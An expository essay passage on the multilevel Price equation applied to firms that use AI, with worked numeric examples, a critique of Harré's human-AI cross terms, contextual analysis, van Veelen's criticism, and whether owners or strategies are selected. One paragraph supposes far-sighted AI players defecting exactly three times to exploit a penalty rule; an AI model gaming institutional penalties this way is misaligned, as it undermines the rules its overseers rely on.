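A third level requires one more substitution. We start with nations as the competitors, then use the Price equation to expand the change inside each nation into changes between and within its firms, and then do the same for each firm. *The generalized Price equation* (2020) sets out this repeated expansion for nested groups in general. The result is:

w̄Δz̄ = selection between nations + selection between firms in the same nation + selection within firms + transmission

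Suppose four firms have 100 units each, with cautious shares of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent, and the growth rule stays the same. The two most cautious firms are in one nation and the other two are in another. Selection between nations contributes +0.032 to the change in the overall cautious share, selection between firms in the same nation +0.008, and selection within firms −0.040. These sum to zero, so the overall share stays at 50 percent.

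Now move the border so that the 80 and 20 percent firms share a nation, as do the 60 and 40 percent firms.

| Firms in each nation | Between nations | Between firms in a nation | Within firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60%; 40% and 20% | +0.032 | +0.008 | −0.040 |
| 80% and 20%; 60% and 40% | 0 | +0.040 | −0.040 |

Every unit grows as before, but the between-nation term has disappeared. Nations never affected growth in this example, because a unit's growth depends only on its own behaviour and its firm's. A positive between-nation term can therefore arise just because fast-growing firms happen to be in the same country.

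### Harré's equation for humans and AI

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies the multilevel Price equation to companies that employ both people and AI systems. It treats a company as a set of linked games that its members play, an idea from the economist Masahiko Aoki. Unlike obedient AI, the AI systems in the paper can pursue their own goals, but the equation does not depend on that.

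The trait in Harré's equation is performance, π, which he keeps separate from fitness. Performance is how well a person or AI system does its job, such as the quality of a person's output or the accuracy of an AI system. Fitness is success in gaining resources and influence. Harré suggests measuring it by promotions, pay or control over budgets for people, and by how often people use them and how much computing power they receive for AI systems. An obedient AI can have high fitness without wanting anything, because managers decide how widely to deploy it.

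Performance and fitness are distinct, so a division that performs badly can still have high fitness if it is good at winning budgets. If most divisions are like that, the covariance between performance and fitness is negative and the company's average performance falls.

With h for humans and a for AI systems, Harré's equation is:

w̄Δπ̄ = Cov(W, Π) + E[Cov(wₕ, πₕ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, πₐ)] + E[Cov(wₕ, πₐ)] + E[Cov(wₐ, πₕ)]

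W and Π are the fitness and average performance of each group, which can be a team, a division or a firm. Two of the within-group covariances compare people with people and AI systems with AI systems. The other two are cross terms, which relate the fitness of one type to the performance of the other. For example, Cov(wₕ, πₐ) would be positive if successful employees got the best AI tools, and negative if the most capable employees got worse ones. Cov(wₐ, πₕ) would be negative if a company mainly used its most widely deployed AI to help its weakest staff.

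### When the cross terms are correct

These are sensible questions to ask about a company, but the terms must also add up to the change in average performance, which a small example can test. A law firm has two teams, each with one lawyer and one AI system. Fitness is the growth of the budget that the firm gives each lawyer and AI system, performance is the number of contracts each completes in a week, and all four budgets start equal.

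| | Growth factor | Contracts per week |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1, lawyer | 1.2 | 60 |
| Team 1, AI | 1.4 | 50 |
| Team 2, lawyer | 1.6 | 60 |
| Team 2, AI | 1.4 | 70 |

Suppose the firm expands whole teams. Each member starts with half of its team's budget, so the growth factors are 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 for team 1 and 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5 for team 2. The teams complete 110 and 130 contracts. The covariance between growth and contracts completed is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and dividing it by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives a rise of 0.71 contracts per team.

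Harré's terms give the same answer if we use each member's contribution to its team's growth as its fitness. The lawyers perform equally well and the AI systems contribute equally to growth, so three of the four covariances are zero. The fourth, between the lawyers' fitness and the AI systems' performance, is 0.1 × 10 = 1. The better AI system spreads because it is on the same team as the lawyer whose budget is growing faster.

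The agreement always holds when a pair's fitness is wₕ + wₐ and its performance is πₕ + πₐ, because the covariance of the two sums expands into Harré's four covariances. His cross terms are therefore exact if every member of a group is a human-AI pair whose fitness and performance add up in this way. If, for example, the AI doubles whatever its lawyer can do, the pair's performance is a product and the cross terms are not exact.

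Now suppose the firm treats the four as a single pool and expands each one separately. Average performance is 60 contracts before the budgets grow and (1.2 × 60 + 1.4 × 50 + 1.6 × 60 + 1.4 × 70)/5.6 = 60 afterwards. But the cross term between the lawyers' fitness and the AI systems' performance, calculated from each member's own growth factor, is 0.2 × 10 = 2. Harré's equation would therefore give a rise of 1.43 contracts even though the average has not changed.

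Gardner's description of selection helps to explain the error. A selection covariance needs a unit that has both the trait and the success. In a cross term, a person has the success and an AI system has the trait, so only the pair can be the unit, and only if the firm expands them together.

For a pooled workforce in which humans make up a fraction q, the correct covariance is:

Cov(w, π) = q Covₕ(w, π) + (1 − q) Covₐ(w, π) + q(1 − q)(w̄ₕ − w̄ₐ)(π̄ₕ − π̄ₐ)

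This is the multilevel equation again, with humans and AI systems as the two groups. The covariance within each type is weighted by that type's share of the workforce. The extra term is the difference in mean fitness times the difference in mean performance, multiplied by q(1 − q). Who works with whom affects this term only through the growth that results.

The extra term can matter even when Harré's cross terms are zero. Suppose a call centre has 20 people, who each resolve 60 percent of their calls, and 80 AI agents, which each resolve 70 percent. The company keeps the number of people constant and increases the number of AI agents by half. The extra term is 0.2 × 0.8 × (−0.5) × (−10) = 0.8, and the average resolution rate rises by 0.8/1.4 = 0.57 points, from 68 percent to 68.6. All of Harré's within-group terms are zero because every person and AI agent matches the average of their own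 type. By his method, the cross terms would also be zero in any company where every person worked equally with every AI system, however much the people and the systems differed.

Someone using the pooled formula still has to put human and AI fitness on one scale. Budgets can be compared in dollars, but it is unclear how many promotions equal one software deployment. Gardner discusses a similar difficulty in insect colonies, whose members differ in sex and caste. He calculates a separate covariance for each class, then weights the classes by their expected long-term contribution to the population. He warns that the total success of a mixed group may be a meaningless quantity. He would also separate out changes that occur only because one class does better for reasons unrelated to the trait. If the call centre added AI agents because they were cheap, the average resolution rate would rise even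 though the agents' higher rate had nothing to do with their spread.

### Group size and learning

Harré's detailed formulas also give every group the same weight, whatever its size. This makes no difference for Ingram and Jessop, which start at the same size. But suppose Ingram had only 20 units and Jessop had 180, with the same cautious shares as before. Equal weights would still give a between-group term of +0.072 and a within-group term of −0.032, so caution would appear to spread. Weighting the firms by size reduces the between-group term to +0.026, and the overall cautious share falls from 26 percent to 25.5 percent. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* instead weights each group by its fraction of the population.

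The transmission term is a larger omission. Harré's equation contains only covariances between fitness and performance, so it leaves out any improvement that does not come from differences in growth. If a company trains all its staff and their performance rises by five points while every budget stays the same, the full Price equation puts all five points in the transmission term, but Harré's equation gives no change.

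This gap is odd in an account of firms that use AI, and Harré gives learning a large role. He notes that AI systems can adapt within milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and institutions take months or years. Adding a transmission term would fill the gap without changing the rest of the equation.

### Rules that change the covariances

Harré's most useful idea may be that a company's rules can change which of its members succeed. He borrows his rules from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. She found that successful communities tended to have eight features, including clear boundaries, monitoring, cheap ways to settle disputes, a say for the people the rules affect, and punishments that increase with repeated offences. Harré calls such features "alignment operators" and argues that they can weaken harmful competition inside a group.

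In the insurer example, a rule of this kind would reduce the advantage of units that don't check claims. Suppose both firms impose a fine that lowers the growth factor of each incautious unit by 0.15. The within-group term shrinks from −0.032 to −0.008, the between-group term rises slightly to +0.086, and the overall cautious share reaches 55.8 percent instead of 52.9. Mean fitness falls from 1.4 to 1.325, so the rule makes caution more common but slows growth, at least if nobody receives the money from the fines.

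Harré gives each set of rules a fitness equal to the benefits from how people and AI systems perform and work together, minus the cost of monitoring and enforcement. Sets of rules then spread according to the replicator equation, so a rule that improves behaviour can still disappear if it costs too much to monitor and enforce.

His worked example is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, or betraying the other, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. If both cooperate, each serves one year in prison. If both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, that player goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does.

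Harré adds a penalty of λk years for a player who defects, where k is the number of defections on that player's record and λ sets the severity. Once λk is greater than 1, the penalty outweighs the year that defecting saves, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. With λ = 0.4, the institution's record reverses the original incentive once it shows three defections by that player.

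Harré also expects players who look ahead, especially AI systems, to avoid building up a record, but his penalty gives them little reason to, because a record does not hurt a player who cooperates from then on. With λ = 0.4, the first defection saves a full year, the second saves 0.6 years and the third saves 0.2, so such a player should defect three times and then stop, unless the other player retaliates. If offences gradually fade from the record, as Harré suggests they might, defecting will eventually be worthwhile again. A fixed penalty of more than a year for each defection would deter every defection, but it would punish honest mistakes more harshly.

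The players could be people with obedient AIs instead of AIs with their own goals. For example, two division heads could face the same dilemma over a shared budget, and the penalties would then have to fall on the division heads.

Harré does not calculate any covariances for this game. If the penalties work and everyone cooperates, everyone serves the same sentence. Performance then no longer varies within the group, so the within-group term is zero. That fits his claim that good rules weaken competition inside a group, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a real company.

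### Harré's case studies

Harré's case studies don't show this either. They cover trading firms, Amazon's staff scheduling, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and lobster fishing in Maine. In each case he identifies rules that resemble Ostrom's or notes their absence. For instance, lobster fishers who defend a territory first warn intruders verbally, then interfere with their traps, and may finally destroy equipment or exclude them. Harré argues that groups that cooperate and conserve lobsters do better in the long run, which would be selection between groups, but he gives no growth rates for the groups.

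Harré describes an Amazon scheduling algorithm that assigned workers shifts less than eight hours apart. Absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the system. Harré counts this as selection against rules that violate Ostrom's principles. It could be selection if the competitors are scheduling systems inside Amazon. But if the competitors are firms, this is a change within one firm, and it belongs in the transmission term, which Harré's equation lacks.

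None of the case studies estimates a between-group, within-group or cross term, although economists do estimate the first two for productivity from firms' records. Harré lists measuring the cross terms in real organisations as an open question. Before collecting data, researchers would need to establish whether the company expands its people and AI systems together or separately, because the correct formula depends on this.

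## When do the two terms describe causes, and when only bookkeeping?

The Price equation holds for any data because its two sides are the same quantity written in two ways. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, retells two of Price's examples. A shopper fills her basket with a grocer's best apples, and the average apple in the basket is better than the average apple in the shop. A chemist mixes several flasks of solution, pouring more from the stronger ones, and the mixture is stronger than the average flask. The selection term is positive in both cases. But if the best apples are also the reddest, the selection term for redness is positive too, even though the shopper never considered colour. A positive term shows that a trait and success went together, but not whether the trait caused the success.

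### A between-group term when firms have no effect

The multilevel equation has the same weakness. In the insurer example, 80 percent of Ingram's units and 20 percent of Jessop's were cautious, and their checking improved a file that the whole firm shared. Now suppose each unit keeps its own records. A cautious unit grows faster because its records are better, but other units don't benefit from them. In either firm, a unit's growth factor is 1 + 0.5z, which is 1.5 for a cautious unit and 1.0 for any other.

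Ingram grows by a factor of 1.4 and Jessop by 1.1, only because Ingram has more cautious units. The between-group term is 0.3 × 0.15 = +0.045, and the within-group term is 0.5 × 0.16 = +0.080. Yet a unit that moved from Jessop to Ingram would grow as fast as before. If we instead grouped the units by the first letter of their managers' surnames, the between-group term would also be positive whenever cautious managers were more common in one half of the alphabet.

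Okasha calls this a cross-level by-product, because selection among the members has produced a difference between the groups.

### Contextual analysis

One remedy is to ask whether a unit's firm makes any difference to its growth once we know the unit's own trait. Social scientists ask a similar question about schools when they separate the effect of a pupil's own family income from the effect of the average income at the school. The biologists Lorraine Heisler and John Damuth brought the method, contextual analysis, into the study of group selection in 1987. It fits this regression:

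w = a + b₁z + b₂Z + error

Here z is the unit's own trait and Z is the average trait in its firm. The coefficient b₁ compares units that differ in their own trait but belong to similar firms. The coefficient b₂ compares units that have the same trait but belong to firms with different averages. Putting the regression into the covariance between growth and the trait gives:

Cov(w, z) = b₁Var(z) + b₂Var(Z)

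The part with b₁ is the unit effect, and the part with b₂ is the firm effect. In the original example, the growth factor was 1 + p − 0.2z, where p was the firm's cautious share, so b₁ is −0.2 and b₂ is 1. The trait's variance is 0.25 across all units and 0.09 between the two firms' averages, so the unit effect is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05 and the firm effect is 1 × 0.09 = +0.09. They add up to +0.04, the same total as the Price equation's two terms, +0.072 and −0.032.

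The two methods classify 0.018 of the change differently. Ingram has more cautious units than Jessop, so it does more checking, which slows its growth. The Price equation includes this slowdown in the between-group term because it affects how fast the firms grow. Contextual analysis includes it in the unit effect because checking would slow a cautious unit in any firm.

In the version without a shared file, b₂ is zero. The firm effect disappears, and the unit effect accounts for the whole +0.125.

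### When every firm grows at the same rate

Contextual analysis has a problem case too. Suppose head office lets each insurer's budget grow by exactly 40 percent, and the units inside each firm compete for it. Cautious units are slower and lose some of the money to the others. A unit's growth factor is 1.4 − 0.2(z − p), so both firms grow by a factor of 1.4 whatever their cautious share. Biologists call this soft selection, where each group has a fixed number of places to fill.

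A cautious unit grows by 1.36 at Ingram and by 1.24 at Jessop, because fewer of its rivals at Ingram are incautious. This difference appears in the regression as b₂ = +0.2, which gives a firm effect of +0.018 even though neither firm has grown faster than the other.

| Growth factor of a unit | Between-group term | Within-group term | Firm effect | Unit effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + p − 0.2z (shared file) | +0.072 | −0.032 | +0.090 | −0.050 | +0.040 |
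| 1 + 0.5z (separate records) | +0.045 | +0.080 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 1.4 − 0.2(z − p) (fixed budgets) | 0 | −0.032 | +0.018 | −0.050 | −0.032 |

Okasha compared the two methods and on balance preferred contextual analysis, though he recognised that soft selection counts against it. *Beyond formal equivalence* cites him and Ciprian Jeler for the view that contextual analysis may represent the causes better when selection on individuals contributes to differences between groups. The Price split can still be right if the difference between groups comes from selection at the higher level.

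For owners of AI, the choice should depend on what we want to know. With fixed budgets, no resources move between the firms, so someone studying which firms end up in control should report a between-firm effect of zero. But a cautious unit fares better among cautious colleagues, so someone studying whether caution will survive has reason to care about the +0.018.

### Van Veelen's criticism

Contextual analysis assumes that the effects of a unit and its firm simply add up. Assumptions like this are central to a long-running criticism of the Price equation by Matthijs van Veelen, an economist at the University of Amsterdam. He argued in *The problem with the price equation* (2020) that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless. They have a meaningful interpretation in certain simple linear models, but not in general.

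In his 2025 paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen develops this into an alternative. He shows that there is a family of Price-like equations, one for each statistical model of how fitness depends on traits. All of them are identities and equally general, so the fact that the familiar one is always true is no reason to prefer it.

Van Veelen demonstrates this with artificial data. The population has 2,500 parents at each of eleven trait values from 0 to 1, and a parent with trait p has 1 + p² offspring on average. The usual straight-line regression gave a slope of 0.984, although the true coefficient on p was zero. When he added a squared term, the estimates were 0.040 for p and 0.944 for p², close to the true values of 0 and 1. Both regressions gave equations that matched the change in the average trait value exactly.

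The slope of the straight line also depends on who is in the population. Under the same rule, a population with only the values 0.1 and 0.3 has a slope of 0.4, and one with only 0.7 and 0.9 has a slope of 1.6. Treating the slope as "the effect of the trait" would therefore give a different effect whenever the population changed. Van Veelen regards such shifting coefficients as a sign that the model is misspecified, meaning that it has the wrong form for the process under study.

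The same problem arises with altruism. Under Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the altruist, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how closely the two are related. The original insurers fit this rule if we let r measure how strongly cautious units cluster. On average, a cautious unit belongs to a firm that is 68 percent cautious, and any other unit belongs to one that is 32 percent cautious, so r is the difference, 0.36. The benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.2, so rb is 0.36, which is greater than c, and caution spreads.

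We could leave the firms out and relate a unit's growth only to its own caution. Across both firms, cautious units grow by 1.48 on average and others by 1.32, so the slope is +0.16. This version also gives the correct direction of change, but it implies that checking claims makes a unit grow faster, when it slows growth in both firms. Van Veelen argues that biologists are right to reject this version for social behaviour, and that they should also reject the standard Hamilton's rule when it leaves out something that matters.

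Contextual analysis can leave out an interaction. Suppose only cautious units know how to use the shared file, so that a unit's growth factor is 1 + pz − 0.2z. At Ingram, cautious units grow by 1.6 and the others by 1.0. At Jessop, every unit grows by 1.0. Contextual analysis gives a unit coefficient of 0.3 and a firm coefficient of 0.5. But being cautious adds 0.6 to a unit's growth at Ingram and nothing at Jessop, so 0.3 is wrong for both firms. If the two firms' cautious shares were 90 and 50 percent instead, the coefficients would be about 0.41 and 0.79, even though the growth rule would be the same. Adding a term for the product pz would make the coefficients constant again.

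According to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, Price himself raised a related doubt in August 1973, when he told Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it did not distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population.

### Replies from Gardner, Frank and others

Defenders of the equation mostly accept that it is an identity but deny that this makes it useless. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner argues that its main value is in providing a general theory of selection, rather than in predicting change. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, which applies the equation to the complexity of songs as people learn them from one another, gives a similar reply. It concedes that the right-hand side contains the same information as the left in another format, but argues that critics who call the equation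 trivial for that reason have missed the point.

A reviewer of *The general version of Hamilton's rule* raised a more specific objection in the published peer reviews. The reviewer said that supporters of the equation use covariances to describe a population, as an average does, and don't claim to infer anything from data. Van Veelen answered that he had considered theoretical models as well as data, and that a model can also have the wrong form. He also thought that describing a population without asking about sample size or statistical significance was not a serious empirical study.

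The same reviewer noted that van Veelen's more general equation does not change the covariance form, in which selection is Cov(w, z), and van Veelen agreed. Replacing actual fitness with the fitness that a regression predicts leaves the covariance unchanged, as long as the regression includes a constant and a linear term for the trait. If the average reviewed share fell by 4.17 points because companies grew at different rates, it fell by that much under any model of why their growth differed. His criticism applies only when someone divides the covariance into a cost and a benefit, or a unit effect and a firm effect, and treats the parts as causes.

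*Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on van Veelen's work, points out that his method does not predict the outcome of selection either, because the outcome must be specified in advance. According to the commentary, the method's advantage is that its parameters meaningfully describe an interaction without assuming what form the interaction takes.

Frank (2026) addresses the same issue in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, though he does not mention van Veelen. He derives the Price equation from the rule for the change in a product. If z = bx, the change in z is the old b times the change in x, plus the new x times the change in b. This is algebra and requires no causal assumptions. In Frank's account, the equation becomes causal only when someone interprets the coefficients as effects and chooses a counterfactual, meaning a comparison with what would have happened if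 some things had changed while others stayed fixed.

Economists use the same algebra, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study pay gaps. Suppose one group of workers averages 16 years of education and earns 4,000 dollars for each year of it, while another averages 14 years and earns 3,500. The average salaries are 64,000 and 49,000 dollars. At the first group's rate, the two missing years of education account for 8,000 dollars of the gap. The lower rate, applied to the second group's 14 years, accounts for the other 7,000. That 7,000 might reflect discrimination or something the calculation leaves out, such as what people studied. If we used the second group's rate to value the missing years, the two amounts would swap. Frank notes that economists have spent decades on these problems, and he thinks their lessons apply to any decomposition of this type.

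The University of Amsterdam's announcement of van Veelen's paper, *The science of sacrifice* (2025), quotes him as saying that the result closes the debate. That seems premature. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies published in October 2026, still treats the debate as active and argues that it persists partly because researchers use similar equations to answer different questions. Despite the dispute, Frank and van Veelen both hold that the algebra alone doesn't identify causes, and that identifying them requires assumptions about how traits affect growth.

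### Why one period does not forecast the next

One year's terms aren't enough to calculate the next year's, even if the causes stay the same. Biologists call this dynamic insufficiency. The equation requires the covariance between growth and the trait in each new period, and it includes no rule for calculating that covariance from the previous one.

The overall cautious share at the two insurers peaked after five periods, even though the growth rule stayed the same. Between the first period and the sixth, the between-group term fell from +0.072 to +0.035, and the within-group term went from −0.032 to −0.039. An analyst who projected the first period's figures forward would have expected caution to keep spreading.

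In the sixth period, the coefficients in the contextual regression are still 1 and −0.2, because they match the rule by which units grow. But the variance between firms has shrunk, because Ingram now has 86 percent of all units. This is the distinction between selection pressure and the state of the population that Price missed in his own equation. To forecast, we need both a constant rule and a description of the population it applies to.

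Even a correct growth rule may not be enough to predict later periods. Van Veelen's example of a dynamically insufficient model gives the traits of the next generation but not who will interact with whom. For firms, the missing information is which units will belong to which firm. After one period, 52.9 percent of all units are cautious. If the units stay where they are, the share rises to 55.7 percent after the second period. If the two insurers merge and redistribute their units so that every division has the same mix, it falls to 49.4 percent. Van Veelen complains that researchers often also use the term "dynamic insufficiency" when their regression coefficients change, which he considers a sign of a badly chosen model. Fixing a badly chosen model requires a better account of how traits affect growth, while fixing dynamic insufficiency requires facts about mergers, hiring and reorganisation.

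A further difficulty with owners of AI is that the growth rule itself may not last. A company that loses customers because its human reviewers are slow may stop losing them once customers see a rival make an expensive mistake. A new model that checks claims at almost no cost would reduce the 0.2 by which caution lowers a unit's growth, possibly within a single period.

### Luck among a few competitors

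Fitness here means actual growth, so the selection term in the Price equation includes luck. A causal claim is about expected fitness, the average growth a competitor would have if the same period were repeated many times under the same conditions.

Luck alone can produce a between-group term, just as coin tosses could open a gap in growth when there were only two freight brokers. If caution has no effect and a fair coin toss for each insurer decides whether it grows by 1.2 or 1.6, then in one year out of four, on average, only Ingram grows by 1.6. The term in those years is 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.06, almost as large as the +0.072 that arose when caution did help the firm. A term of −0.06 is equally likely, so the expected value is zero.

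All the units in a firm share its luck, so 200 units still provide only two observations at the level of firms. A straight line through two points always fits perfectly, so the regression leaves no scatter from which to judge how reliable the firm effect is.

Even with a few more firms, caution and growth can be correlated by chance. Suppose an industry has three cautious firms and three incautious ones, and caution makes no difference to growth. The three cautious firms will still be the three fastest-growing one time in 20. With five of each kind, the chance that the cautious firms will be the five fastest-growing is one in 252. Following the same six firms for ten years gives less information than following 60 firms for one year, because one lucky contract or one gifted chief executive can help a firm for the whole decade.

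Complete records do not remove the problem. A regulator with the accounts of all five companies that develop the most advanced AI would know exactly how fast each had grown, but would still have only five results from a process that could have turned out differently. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* separates a biological population, which one can count completely, from the process that generated it. Van Veelen describes the idea that sampling is not a concern when the data cover the whole population as a widespread but incorrect intuition.

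### What researchers would have to measure or vary

Firms differ in many ways, and the differences tend to be correlated. As a result, a characteristic that helps firms grow can fail to become more common. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe (2016) call this confounded selection in *Confounded, augmented and constrained replicator dynamics*. They point out that firms compete for workers and capital as well as customers, and that these markets may favour different characteristics.

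For example, take 100 insurers of equal size, half of which review most of their AI's decisions. Suppose heavy review adds 0.05 to a firm's growth factor, because customers trust it, and a contract for cheap computing adds 0.2. Only 10 of the 50 heavy reviewers have such a contract, compared with 40 of the 50 light reviewers. If a firm with neither advantage has a growth factor of 1.2, heavy reviewers average 1.29 and light reviewers 1.36. The heavy reviewers' share of the industry falls from 50 percent to 48.7 percent, even though review helps every firm that does it.

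Holm and colleagues regress growth on all the relevant characteristics together, then use the covariances between characteristics to trace the indirect effects. Here heavy review contributes 0.05 × 0.25 = +0.0125 to the selection term directly. Its indirect contribution, through cheap computing, is 0.2 × (−0.15) = −0.03, where −0.15 is the covariance between heavy review and having a contract. The two sum to −0.0175. Holm and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. In a real industry it works only if researchers have measured the characteristic that matters, and they may not have thought to ask about computing contracts. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, a study of online communities, takes a similar precaution and interprets fitness as a cultural trait's payoff only where researchers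 can draw a direct causal link.

Researchers who run an experiment don't have to guess what to measure. An insurance group with 40 subsidiaries could choose 20 at random and make 80 percent of the units in them cautious, and 20 percent in the other subsidiaries. It would also choose the cautious units within each subsidiary at random. Comparing cautious and incautious units in the same subsidiary would then show how much a unit loses by being cautious. Comparing cautious units across the two kinds of subsidiary would show how much a unit gains from cautious colleagues. If the loss differed between the two kinds, the researchers would need an interaction term.

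This experiment would be easier with obedient AI than with human staff. Employees told to check every claim may skip some when they are busy, whereas an obedient AI would follow its instructions every time. The researchers could also give cautious units and the others the same AI configuration, except for the line about checking.

An experiment across competing firms is harder to interpret, because one firm's gain may be another's loss. Suppose quick quotes let half the brokers in a market grow by 10 percent, entirely by taking customers from the other half, who shrink by 10 percent. The 20-point difference is a real selective advantage while only some brokers quote quickly. If all did, none would grow, so researchers would also need to vary how many firms in a market adopt the practice. That requires many separate markets, such as towns served by different brokers, whereas the developers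 of the largest AI models compete in a single world market.

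## Is it the owner that is selected, or the strategy the owner follows?

When Corran copied Dunmore's strategy of answering quickly, the strategy spread before any broker had grown. Whether that counts as selection depends on whether we track the owners, who hold the resources and persist from year to year, or the strategies, which owners copy from one another.

### Ten owners and one strategy

Ten owners each control a tenth of the computing power in a market. Two of them delegate every decision to AI, while the other eight have people review every decision. Over a year, four of the eight switch to full delegation, and each owner still controls a tenth of the computing power. The share under full delegation therefore rises from 20 percent to 60 percent.

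Suppose we treat owners as the units and give each a trait of 1 if it delegates and 0 if it doesn't. Every owner has a fitness of 1, so the covariance between fitness and the trait is zero, and so is the selection term. Four owners, each with a tenth of the resources, switch from 0 to 1. The transmission term is therefore 4 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, which is the whole rise.

If we count strategies instead, delegation's share has tripled from 20 percent to 60, so its fitness is 3. Reviewing has fallen from 80 percent to 40, so its fitness is 0.5. Mean fitness is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, and the covariance is 0.2 × 3 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each strategy has the same trait value at the end of the year as at the start (1 for delegation, 0 for reviewing), so the transmission term is zero and the whole rise is due to selection.

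The totals are equal because both counts cover the same computing power before and after, but the counts trace its ancestry differently. The computing power of an owner that switched strategies descends from that owner if we count owners, and from the delegators the owner copied if we count strategies.

Usually some owners will grow while others copy. If the two original delegators also grow by half during the year, delegation ends with 63.6 percent of the computing power, a rise of 43.6 points. When we count owners, selection accounts for 7.3 of those points and transmission for 36.4, but when we count strategies, selection accounts for the whole rise.

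### The case for owners

A strategy can't own money or sign contracts. When customers switch brokers, their money goes to a company, and its directors may spend it on something quite different from the strategy that attracted those customers.

*How evolution opens the black box of market competition*, an essay from the blog Fresh Economic Thinking, argues that markets select whole firms in this way, whatever the firms are trying to achieve. In its example, four firms have 20 employees each, of whom 20, 15, 10 and 5 cooperate with their colleagues. The least cooperative firm is the least efficient and closes. The most cooperative one expands to take its place, and the number of cooperators in the market rises from 50 to 65. But the expanding firm has to find or teach 20 more people who cooperate, so even growth by a single owner involves copying a way of working.

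Hodgson and Knudsen give the case for firms a stricter form. They set four conditions that anything must meet to be an interactor, using the probability that one thing will expire if another does:

- If the interactor expires, each of its replicators will almost certainly expire too. (The probability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number.)
- The replicators are parts of the interactor and deal with the outside world through it.
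- The interactor and anything outside this set of replicators can each survive the other's end. (The probability that one will expire because the other has is less than ε.)
- The interactor's properties determine how many successors its replicators can expect.

A firm meets these conditions if its replicators are its routines. Its employees' personal habits are not among these replicators, because people take their habits to the next job. A team inside a firm usually fails the third condition, since it rarely outlives the firm. Takeovers are harder to classify, but Hodgson and Knudsen decide that a firm taken over by a rival has not expired as long as some of its structure survives.

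Their first condition concerns one firm's own copy of a routine. If ten firms run the same routine and one goes bankrupt, only one copy is lost. The conditions therefore support treating firms as interactors, but they don't show that a firm will outlast its strategy.

### The case for strategies

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter treated routines as the genes of economic life and firms as the units that competition selects. A routine is an organisation's way of responding to a cue, such as what a broker's staff do when someone asks for a price. It depends on several people whose habits fit together. Hodgson and Knudsen stress that a routine is a disposition and not the behaviour itself, so a firm that closes at weekends still has its routines on Sunday.

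Routines spread when employees change jobs, when consultants carry methods from one client to the next, and when a firm models its second plant on its first. A law or an employers' association can also spread them. To decide whether this spreading is true replication, Hodgson and Knudsen use four criteria from the anthropologist Robert Aunger. The original must help to cause the copy, the two must be similar, the copy must get from the original the information that makes them similar, and there must be two where there was one.

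These criteria matter for the ten owners. Suppose the four owners that switched had never heard of the two delegators, and switched because they noticed that AI had become cheap and reliable. Then they copied nobody, and their delegation descends from their own earlier reviewing. Delegation has a fitness of 1, and its whole rise belongs to the transmission term even if we count strategies. Market shares would look the same if the four had copied the delegators, so someone who counts strategies needs to find out who learned from whom.

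Some writers would call delegation a meme, but Hodgson and Knudsen avoid the word because its supporters can't agree whether a meme is an idea, an instruction or a piece of behaviour. In this example, the meme could be the belief that AI decisions are good enough, the instruction to send quotes without approval, or the act of sending them. An owner may hold the belief for years before giving the instruction, so the three would have different fitness values over the same period.

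Hodgson and Knudsen also distinguish two meanings of selection. In subset selection, some members of a set remain and others go, as when bankruptcy removes a few owners. In successor selection, some members leave more copies than others, as delegation did. They also count it as selection when managers choose among routines by how efficient they think the routines are, before any customer has responded, which the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selection.

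But managers can be wrong. A fitness of 3 shows that owners thought delegation was worth copying, but it doesn't show that delegation helped anyone grow, and no owner in the example grew. A management fad can have a high fitness as a strategy while slowing down every company that adopts it, and only the count by owner would show the damage.

### Imperfect copies and deliberate redesign

Routines spread less directly than genes, which copy their own structure. An imitator sees what another organisation does and builds something that produces similar behaviour. A broker that copies a rival's speed may not know about the credit check that made the speed safe. It may also copy something irrelevant, such as the style of the rival's emails. Hodgson and Knudsen concede that habits and routines are much less durable than genes and are copied much less accurately, and they accept that selection on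 routines cannot achieve much if copying is too noisy.

The Price equation can include copying errors. Suppose the four imitators delegate only three quarters of their decisions because they keep the largest contracts for people. The average share of decisions delegated then rises from 20 to 50 percent. If we count owners, selection is still zero and transmission is +30 points. If we count strategies and treat the imitators' version as a descendant of the original, selection is +40 points and transmission is −10, because the imitators delegate less than the owners they copied.

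A more serious objection is that owners redesign their strategies deliberately. They foresee problems, hire advisers and rewrite their rules rather than waiting for mistakes to produce new strategies. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that selection can act on variation whether it comes from accident, experiment or design. They are right about that, but if owners rewrite a strategy every few months, few versions will last long enough for differences in growth or copying to affect them much. Changes in the strategy would then mainly reflect what its owners were thinking.

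The answer therefore depends on how well organisations preserve what they copy. Hodgson and Knudsen draw on case studies of organisations copying technologies, management procedures, accounting conventions and the division of companies into separate units. Successful transfers typically combined written instructions with personal example, advice and frequent contact, and the receiving organisation had to be flexible enough to fit in the new routine. Hodgson and Knudsen expect organisations to be worse imitators than people, because the human ability to imitate evolved over millions of years, whereas complex organisations are recent and may have only a limited ability to tell which parts of a practice matter.

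Hodgson and Knudsen conclude from research on mergers that teams and routines seldom survive intact, although a takeover might seem the best way to transfer routines, since the buyer can examine everything and order the staff to continue. Acquisitions tend to work better when the target is small and the buyer replaces its culture.

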